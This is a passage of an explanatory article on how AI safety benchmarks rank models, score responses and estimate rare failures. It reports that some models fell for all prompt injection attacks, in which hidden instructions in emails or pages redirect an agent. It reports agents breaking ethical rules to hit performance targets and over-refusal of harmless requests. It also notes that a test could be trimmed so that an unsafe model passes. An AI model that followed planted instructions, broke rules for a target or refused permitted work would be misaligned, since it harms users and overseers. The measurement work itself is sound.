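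Coverage-based selection could help by giving each new set of prompts the same spread of subjects and styles as the last, but it could not guarantee the same difficulty. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that neighbouring prompts often differ in difficulty, so replacing a prompt with a similar one could make the test easier or harder. Many of these differences should cancel out over several hundred prompts, and running a few old models on both sets would show whether they do.

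## Why safety suites order the same models differently

Rerunning old models on each new set of prompts can keep one suite's rankings comparable over time, but another suite may still rank the same models differently. The optimisation suites in the SELECTOR experiment also produced different rankings, even though they all used the same measure of performance, how low a value an algorithm found. Safety suites can measure different properties or score the same answers by different rules.

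### How far the suites disagree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares 12 models, acting as agents, on four suites. In AgentHarm, users ask for help with harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and checks whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to meet it. These are the unsafe rates for six of the models:

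| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench, but every AgentDojo attack succeeded against it.

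For the 11 models that finished all four suites, the reported Kendall's W is 0.10 (p = 0.94). The expected W for four unrelated rankings is 0.25, so there is no sign of agreement. Calculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which leads to the same conclusion. InjecAgent adds almost nothing to either figure because ten of the 11 models scored zero on it.

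The AgentDojo results look odd, however. Both AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for all the attacks in one and none in the other. The researchers think these models are so capable that they follow every instruction, including planted ones. They also note that AgentDojo's separate settings, such as banking and travel, rank the models in much the same order, but the settings would agree just as well if all the scores were reversed. The researchers calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus AgentDojo's security score, so if they misunderstood which outcome that score counts, the whole column would be reversed. Correcting for this would raise W to about 0.56, which would be unlikely by chance (p of about 0.01). This is only a possibility, but it weakens the study's evidence that agent suites are unrelated.

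Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) also found disagreement between suites. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, they ran 26 small models, with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, on five suites. A small Gemma model did well on HarmBench, AIR-Bench and BBQ (a test of social bias), but Llama 3.2 led on SimpleSafetyTests. Larger models were not reliably safer. On AIR-Bench, the two smallest versions of GPT-2 scored higher than the larger ones.

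Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much the differences between models' average scores depend on which suites are used. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applies it to 60,112 responses from six models. The suites cover social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), over-refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds.

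The method produces a coefficient, G, for the models' average scores. Let *V* be the variance of the lasting differences between models, meaning those that would remain with other suites and scaffolds of the same general kind. Let *E* be the error variance left in the averages. Then

G = *V* / (*V* + *E*).

Gringras estimates G at 0.25, so *E* is about three times as large as *V*. Most of the error comes from models doing better on some suites than on others. This part of the error is inversely proportional to the number of suites, so going from four suites to 12 would cut *E* to about the size of *V* and raise G to about 0.5. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for 12 suites and twice as many scaffold settings.

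These numbers are very uncertain because the calculation covers only the five models with results on every suite. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, and leaving out the sycophancy suite raises the estimate to 0.58. In an earlier version of the results, Gringras reported a G of 0.00 and said that rankings reversed completely between suites. The revised analysis doesn't support such a strong claim. The combined score could be nearly worthless or quite reliable, and Gringras reasonably concludes that nobody should use such a score to decide whether to deploy a model.

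### What the suites measure

Suites that measure the same property should rank models alike, so the correlations between suites are a clue to how many properties are involved. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce those correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it on the IRT abilities of 134 models on eight suites. One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

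| Factor | Suites | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning that current models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, so a model could still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), although AHB, one of the refusal suites, correlates with TruthfulQA at −0.56.

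The factors' names may not fully describe what the suites in each factor share. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it falls in the same factor as TruthfulQA. AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests, but it shares the third factor with Health-ORSC, a suite about health. These are the only suites that score responses by looking for set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries and treat only the existence of at least two factors as well established. When they fitted the items directly instead of starting from one ability per suite, two factors did better than three on one of their statistical criteria.

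Some suites in the safety category mostly measure something else. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyses the results of 100 open-weight models on six reasoning suites and ten safety suites, with more than 34,000 questions in total. It uses a version of IRT in which each model can have several abilities. The program did not know which suites were supposed to measure what, but it found two main dimensions, which the researchers identify as safety and general reasoning. The table shows how strongly six of the safety suites correlated with each dimension, ignoring whether the correlation was positive or negative:

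| Suite | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

One BBQ question tests for age bias with a story about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model also has to keep track of who is who and what the evidence shows, so a poor reasoner may look prejudiced. On WMDP, stronger reasoners score worse because the benchmark counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe. Replacing BBQ with WMDP in an index could therefore reverse the order of a strong model and a weak one that refuse equally often.

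The dimensions depend on which suites are analyzed, as Ai2 acknowledges. Six of the 16 suites in its study test reasoning, so a reasoning dimension was almost certain to appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning suites and found no such factor, so the two studies don't really conflict. The models in the Ai2 study all came out by March 2025, and BBQ's puzzles may be so easy for newer models that reasoning no longer affects their scores.

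A suite can also lose influence on an index, even if its weight stays the same, when most models score about the same on it. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average in three of HELM Safety's four refusal datasets. The average for HarmBench was 67%, which leaves far more room for models to differ. HELM Safety weights its five tests equally, so a 20-point lead on HarmBench outweighs a four-point deficit on each of the other four. One suite may therefore mostly determine the order of models in an index that looks broad.

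### How the mix of suites decides the winner

The conflict between refusal and over-refusal makes the mix of suites especially important. Suppose a strict model scores 0.95 on refusing harmful requests and 0.60 on answering harmless ones. A balanced model scores 0.85 on both. Here are their averages for three mixes of suites, assuming that all the refusal suites give the same result:

| Suites in the average | Strict model | Balanced model |
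|---|---|---|
| Three refusal, one over-refusal | 0.8625 | 0.85 |
| Two refusal, one over-refusal | 0.833 | 0.85 |
| One of each | 0.775 | 0.85 |

The strict model leads only if refusal has more than 5/7 of the weight, about 71%. When three of the four suites test refusal, refusal has 75%. An evaluator might notice that two of the refusal suites rank models almost identically, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, and drop one to save money. Refusal then has only 67% of the weight, and the balanced model leads.

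The choice of weights is a judgment about harm, and no statistical method can find the right ratio. The strict model assists with harmful requests 10 percentage points less often but refuses harmless ones 25 points more often. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, ranking the strict model first means treating a harmful answer as more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. A ratio of 2.5 seems far too low for requests about biological weapons, and it may be too high for requests to write an insulting poem.

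Choosing prompts for coverage would not avoid the judgment. If someone pooled the prompts from all four suites and selected a subset spread evenly over an embedding space, the share of harmless prompts would depend on how varied their subjects and phrasings were. If the harmless prompts were more varied than the harmful ones, they would get more weight, and the balanced model would probably rank first. But variety in wording has nothing to do with how bad a needless refusal is. It would be better to decide the weights openly or report the two scores separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend separate scores wherever suites measure distinct abilities.

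### How the answers are scored

Suites designed to measure the same thing can still rank models differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five suites whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. They split each suite into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and its scale. For 13 open models, they then applied each scorer to the responses to each set of prompts, giving 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all the scorers graded the same responses, and any difference between scorers came from the scoring.

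The differences were large. These are the approximate unsafe rates that the five scorers gave to the same responses, all to prompts from a suite called ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. A response that explains in general terms how data breaches expose people's information would probably be scored unsafe by the first and safe by the second.

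Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a typical standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across sets of prompts. The standard deviation was larger across scorers for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The comparison also measures changes in the models' scores, not in their order.

They ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it rated nearly everything unsafe. The models at the extremes hardly moved. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusal training had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more. A model adapted for finance moved across nine places, and a medical model across six. Prompts and scorers both varied, so the comparison doesn't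 show which of them caused the movement.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether suites agree about particular harms. If a suite's privacy prompts really measure privacy, its ranking of models on privacy should resemble other suites' privacy rankings more than it resembles its own ranking on fraud. The results for five of the ten categories were:

| Type of harm | Correlation with the same harm in other suites | Correlation with other harms in the same suite |
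|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed the test, all by small margins. For privacy, the choice of suite affected the ranking much more than the type of harm did. This is a problem for anyone who balances test items by harm category, as in the earlier example with eight fraud prompts and two privacy prompts. Two evaluators could give privacy the same share of the items and still rank the models differently because they drew those items from different suites.

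The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Six had the judge check each claim in a response separately, and six had it reach one overall verdict. Some also gave the judge an expert persona. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests under all 12 versions. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. Much of the variation came from small differences in phrasing between instructions of the same type.

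The rankings were steadier than the rates. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings from two versions of the instructions differed on fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and most of the changes were among models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out safer than GLM-5 whenever the judge checked claims separately. When the judge gave an overall verdict, the two were never more than two points apart, and each sometimes ranked as safer. Sonnet was also judging its own responses, which is another reason not to trust such a close result. In a second experiment with three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two pairs out of 15 in opposite orders. The judge and the instructions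 changed together in that experiment, so their effects can't be separated.

Scores also depend on how an evaluator counts responses that are neither safe nor harmful. HELM scores a harmful response 0, a safe one 1 and an unclear one 0.5. Suppose one model refuses half of all harmful requests and complies with the rest, while another responds to everything with gibberish. Both score 0.5. The second model would score 1 if the evaluator counted unclear responses as safe, and 0 if it counted them as harmful.

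How unclear responses are counted can change small models' rankings. Shaik and colleagues found that a GPT-4o judge rated 55% of small models' responses as unclear on HarmBench, compared with 6% on SimpleSafetyTests. They ranked 16 models under several ways of handling those responses, such as counting them as safe, counting them as harmful or leaving them out. A model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and 0.75 on SimpleSafetyTests. Unclear responses were much rarer among larger models on AIR-Bench, so the ranks of leading models would probably change less.

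The form of the question can also change the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions. On the sycophancy questions, the five models' combined safety rate was 34% with multiple choice and 53% with open answers. On BBQ and TruthfulQA, the open versions scored about five or six points higher. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the scoring method changed along with the format.

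One of the scaffolds had a similar effect on the main results. It splits a task into parts, sends each part to the model separately and then combines the answers. The parts usually left out the multiple-choice options. Among the five models tested on every suite, Llama 4 had the lowest overall score when it answered directly but the second-highest with this scaffold. Its score rose by only about one point, while those of the three models it overtook fell by 6 to 15 points. A reader who saw only the rankings might think that Llama 4 had become safer.

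### What choosing prompts could change

Prompt selection can help most when two suites measure the same property with the same scorer but cover different subjects. For example, one refusal suite might consist mainly of fraud prompts and another mainly of privacy prompts. If models have different strengths on those subjects, giving both suites the same mix should bring their rankings closer. The gain could still be small, however. AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office settings use the same kind of attack and the same scoring, and their rankings of the agents agreed closely, with tau between 0.76 and 0.92, so there was little disagreement for a better mix to remove.

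HarmBench's 100 copyright items make up a quarter of the suite, and three studies suggest that they behave differently from the rest. Stewart and colleagues could predict models' answers better when they treated copyright requests as testing a separate ability. Ai2 found that these items were much less closely related to safety than the others. In Zhang's experiment, the unsafe rate on copyright items varied by 39.6 points depending on the judge's instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Scoring the copyright items separately would probably make HarmBench rankings more stable. Coverage-based selection probably would not, because it selects for variety and would tend to keep both requests for song lyrics and requests for malware, which look quite different.

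Evaluators could also reduce disagreement between scorers by keeping only prompts with clear-cut answers, rather than by spreading prompts out. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, scorers agreed most about responses to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose designers had favoured specific requests that a model could clearly fulfil or refuse. They agreed least on HarmEval, whose designers had picked prompts that a classifier rated as highly toxic. The average standard deviation across scorers was about 0.11 for the first two suites and 0.20 for HarmEval.

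But this would make the test easier to score by leaving out the cases that people find hardest to judge, including many about privacy and politics, so a model that handled those cases badly would not score lower. Similarly, Ai2 warns that its own method for identifying the most informative safety questions could help someone remove them to create a test that an unsafe model would pass.

A refusal suite and an over-refusal suite measure different things, however their prompts are selected. Pooling them can hide the conflict. SELECTOR drew all its subsets from one pool of problems, and its results were fairly consistent. Subsets drawn from a pool of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard prompts might also give nearly the same ranking every time, because each would contain a similar mix of harmful and harmless requests, even though the two suites on their own would rank the models in nearly opposite orders.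 Spagliardi and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to validate one safety suite against another, because the suites target different kinds of harm. That seems too strong for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose results are so similar, but it's right for many other pairs.

Prompt selection can't settle disputes about scoring either. Two evaluators could collect the same responses to the same 400 prompts and still publish different rankings because one counts a general explanation as harmful and the other does not. They would have to agree on a scoring rule or publish the ranking under both rules.

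Researchers could use the responses that Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected to test how much item selection can reduce the disagreement between suites, without running the models again. They could apply one scorer to the responses from all five sets of prompts, choose a subset of each set with the same mix of subjects, and check whether the five rankings of the 13 models agree more closely than rankings from random subsets of the same size. Repeating this with the other scorers would show whether the result depends on the scoring rule.

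## Coverage for finding failures instead of ranking models

Even if better prompt selection made safety suites agree on a ranking, the ranking could hide the failures that matter most. Suppose Model J fails 4% of a suite's prompts, all of them requests for crude jokes. Model K fails 3%, including every request for help making a nerve agent, and those requests make up 0.5% of the suite. Ranked by pass rate, K is safer. A short test can preserve this ranking without including any nerve-agent prompts. Leaving them out changes any model's score by at most about half a percentage point, so someone who selects items to preserve the ranking has little reason to keep them.

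Tests for severe failures serve a different purpose from ranking models, because one such failure may be enough to stop a release, regardless of how other models did on the same prompt.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all prompts, and an evaluator draws *n* prompts independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures appear, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

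| Random prompts, no failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing a failure on 0.5% of prompts | Chance of missing a failure on 0.1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 88% | 98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 25-item test can reproduce a ranking well, but a model that passes all 25 random items could still have a failure rate of 11%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion, too rare to measure by plain sampling. It estimates such a probability by multiplying larger ones, each the chance of moving from one level of a score to the next.

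Clean records are still useful when failures are common enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, should change someone's beliefs. Such a record raises the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but it raises the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

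If an AI agent can retry, the meaning of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent has a 5% chance of completing a step on each attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task within 20 step attempts is about 0.01%. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1.6%.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a test in which an agent tries each of four steps ten times and never succeeds. They calculate that an evaluator could then allow at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, and still be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any step in real use than in the test.

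### When the items are not a random sample

The rule of three doesn't apply directly to items chosen for coverage. If five prompts in a pool of 1,000 make a model fail, a random sample of 25 misses all five 88% of the time. An evaluator could instead divide the pool into 25 clusters and pick one prompt at random from each. This method is certain to find a failure if the five prompts form their own cluster, but it misses all five 97.5% of the time if they share a cluster with 195 prompts that don't cause failures. Coverage can therefore do much better or much worse than random sampling, depending on whether the failures are unusual in the features that the evaluator measured.

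A model's failure rate on items chosen for informativeness may also be far from its rate on the full suite, because evaluators pick these items for having divided earlier models. IRT can predict how the model would do on the items left out, but only if the model's failures follow the usual order of difficulty, and a rare failure on an otherwise easy prompt does not follow it.

Near-copies also make a clean record weaker evidence. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, analyses 8,830 responses to 350 repeated prompts. Responses to the same prompt were so alike that, for estimating an average, the whole set was equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains why putting this smaller number into the formula for a clean record can give the wrong answer.

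The chance of finding a failure by rewording a request depends on how failures are spread across requests, as well as on the average failure rate and the correlation between rewordings. For example, suppose an evaluator picks a harmful request at random and tries many rewordings of it. The average failure rate is 10%, and the correlation between results for two rewordings of the same request is 0.1. The effective sample size cannot exceed ten, which suggests at least a 35% chance of seeing no failure. If the model refuses 47% of requests in every wording and fails on 19% of the wordings of each remaining request, the chance of seeing no failure never falls below 47%. With the same average and correlation, that chance can fall towards zero if every request has some wording that makes the model fail.

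Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) supports this advice. It compares methods for calculating confidence intervals on clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters was accurate at all sample sizes.

An evaluator could instead draw prompts at random within each harm category, which gives both coverage and valid bounds but takes a lot of prompts. Bounding the failure rate in one category at 1% requires 299 independent prompts with no failures, so doing it for all 314 AIR-Bench categories would take almost 94,000. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per category. Even if those were independent random draws, a perfect score in one category would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%.

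A bound for a suite also doesn't carry over to real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't asking for anything harmful. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

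Searching for failures can provide more evidence than sampling. Kaur gives the example of a team of attackers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one full campaign by this team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, the same increase would take about 4,400 clean results if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers try, and interpreting its result requires knowing how often such campaigns succeed. Kaur suggests measuring this on a model already known to be unsafe.

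### Items that every model passes

Response-based selection drops items that every earlier model passed, because they don't affect the ranking. Evaluators can still use these items to check a new version of a model, since a failure would show that something has got worse.

Software developers call this regression testing. They rerun old tests after changing a program to check that existing features still work. Fan and colleagues found that new versions of a model often become less safe also, although they did not look specifically at items that every earlier model had passed.

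A failure is also easier to notice on items that models normally pass. If a new version complies with five of 1,000 prompts that every earlier model refused, those five failures stand out. On 1,000 random prompts that models refuse only half the time, the number of failures would typically vary by about 16 between samples, so five more would look like chance.

Coverage-based selection can keep some of these items because it does not use past results. But it may still discard most of them as too similar to others, including the one that would have revealed the regression. Evaluators could keep a separate regression set that covers different types of harm, and leave it out of the ranking. When a model fails an item, they should read the response and repeat the test, since the judge may have made a mistake.

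### Where driving tests succeed and fail

Researchers have also used instance space analysis (ISA) to look for failures in autonomous vehicles. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) mapped simulated driving scenarios to see which conditions made them unsafe.

Their first case study covered 28,946 scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software, run in the LGSVL simulator on four roads from a map of San Francisco. They described each scenario by 61 features, including the car's speed and braking, the weather, the traffic lights, and the distance to other road users. They classed a scenario as unsafe if the car hit something or came too close to it, which happened in 45% of the scenarios.

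ISA kept ten features. Scenarios in the unsafe region of the map had many obstacles, short distances to the nearest one, hard braking and low starting speeds. Combinations of features also mattered. For example, hard braking was generally safe at a red light, where traffic had already slowed, but dangerous at a green light or where there was no light, probably because cars behind were moving at full speed.

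The second case study tested a lane-keeping system in the BeamNG simulator on 1,808 virtual roads. The researchers measured 15 features of each road, such as its length and the angles of its turns, and counted a scenario as unsafe if the car drifted out of its lane. ISA kept three of these features. Failures were most common on roads with sharp turns and many right turns.

The scenarios covered only 32.7% of the possible map in the first case study and 50.0% in the second. Neelofar and Aleti recommend first adding tests to the gaps near unsafe regions. The map's outer boundary depends on the feature values in their data, so the map can't show gaps beyond those values. For example, if the heaviest rain in the data were moderate, the map would show no gap for storms.

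In the follow-up *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) tested whether measurements of the map indicate how many failures a suite finds. They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each of two suites and varied the share of failing scenarios from 5% to 75%. The area of the failing region correlated very strongly with the number of failures. Coverage of the map had a moderate correlation that was not statistically significant, and the total area occupied by the scenarios had almost none.

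The first result is partly circular, because finding the failing region requires knowing which scenarios failed. The coverage results are also hard to interpret, because the researchers set the number of failures in each sample. A better test would be to choose scenarios for coverage without looking at their results, then compare how many kinds of failure they reveal with how many a random sample reveals.

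*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) used 6,122 BeamNG tests, half of which made the car leave its lane. ISA reduced 19 features of the roads and 181 of the car's behaviour to five of each. In a typical failure, the car picked up speed on a long straight section and then had to steer abruptly at a sharp bend.

They trained classifiers to predict which tests would fail. The best one had an F1 score of 0.936, where 1 means it caught every failure and raised no false alarms. But it used measurements of the car's steering and tilt, which are only available after the test has run. With only road features, which an evaluator knows before the test, the score was 0.889. The researchers warn that the classifiers may need retraining if the driving software or simulator changes.

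ISA suits driving tests because many of their features are physical quantities. A program can measure the angle of a bend before the test starts, without anyone having to interpret it. If the map has a gap, an engineer can try to build a road with the missing combination of length and angles. The simulator then records whether the car left its lane, so the test doesn't require a judge model. Making a bend slightly sharper also usually affects the car only slightly, whereas changing one word can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one.

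### Coverage inside a language model

*RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) measures how much of a language model's internal activity a suite of harmful prompts triggers. The researchers first run the model on 100 harmful prompts, record its activity in the middle layers, and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which this activity varies most. In one model, prompts about weapons scored highly on one direction and prompts about self-harm on another.

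Each new prompt gets a score on every direction. Three of the six criteria apply to individual directions. They measure the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly, the share that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and how many levels of intensity the suite reaches. The other three apply to combinations of directions. They measure how many pairs of directions are active together, how many of 32 clusters the prompts reach, and how many clusters include a prompt far from the centre.

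The researchers tested whether these criteria favour useful prompts. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each and prompts from two safety suites, SorryBench and the toxic set of OR-Bench. Starting from a base set, they added different kinds of prompts and measured how much coverage rose. They compared *RACC* with older criteria that track individual neurons:

| Prompts added | *RACC*, SorryBench | *RACC*, OR-Bench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, OR-Bench |
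|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 43.3% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 17.9% | 9.6% | 12.9% |

Adding paraphrases or harmless prompts raised *RACC* coverage only a little, whereas harmless prompts raised coverage under the neuron criteria the most. When a set of 100 prompts covered ten types of harm instead of two, *RACC* coverage was 52% higher, while coverage under the neuron criteria hardly changed.

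This makes *RACC* useful for cleaning up a large collection of prompts. In one test, half the candidates were paraphrases or harmless prompts. When the researchers used *RACC* to select half of the candidates, 70% of those chosen from SorryBench were valid harmful prompts, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria and about 50% expected from random selection.

The evidence that *RACC* can pick out prompts that make a model fail is weaker. On SorryBench, successful attacks raised coverage of the Vicuna model by 7.6%, the same as ordinary harmful prompts. Across other settings on Vicuna, successful attacks raised coverage less than ordinary harmful prompts in 39 of 48 comparisons, although the paper describes the opposite pattern for the individual criteria. *RACC* did better in a separate test, where 70% of the attacks in the pool had failed. Selecting half the pool with *RACC* found an average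 of 110 successful attacks, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria.

*RACC* may also overlook new kinds of harm. Coverage on the three combination criteria fell by 34% when the test prompts came from different harm categories than the prompts used to find the directions. The researchers take this drop as evidence that *RACC* measures specific safety concepts, but it also means that prompts about an unforeseen harm could look less valuable than prompts about a familiar one.

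*RACC* scores prompts and suites, and it can't rank models. Coverage depends on a model's activity as it reads a prompt, so a high score does not show whether the model then refuses. The directions also differ between models, so 80% coverage of one model is not comparable to 80% coverage of another. If evaluators used *RACC* to pick the most revealing prompts for each model, every model would take a different test. Giving all the models the prompts picked for one model would be unfair to that model, as with adversarial rewording. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.
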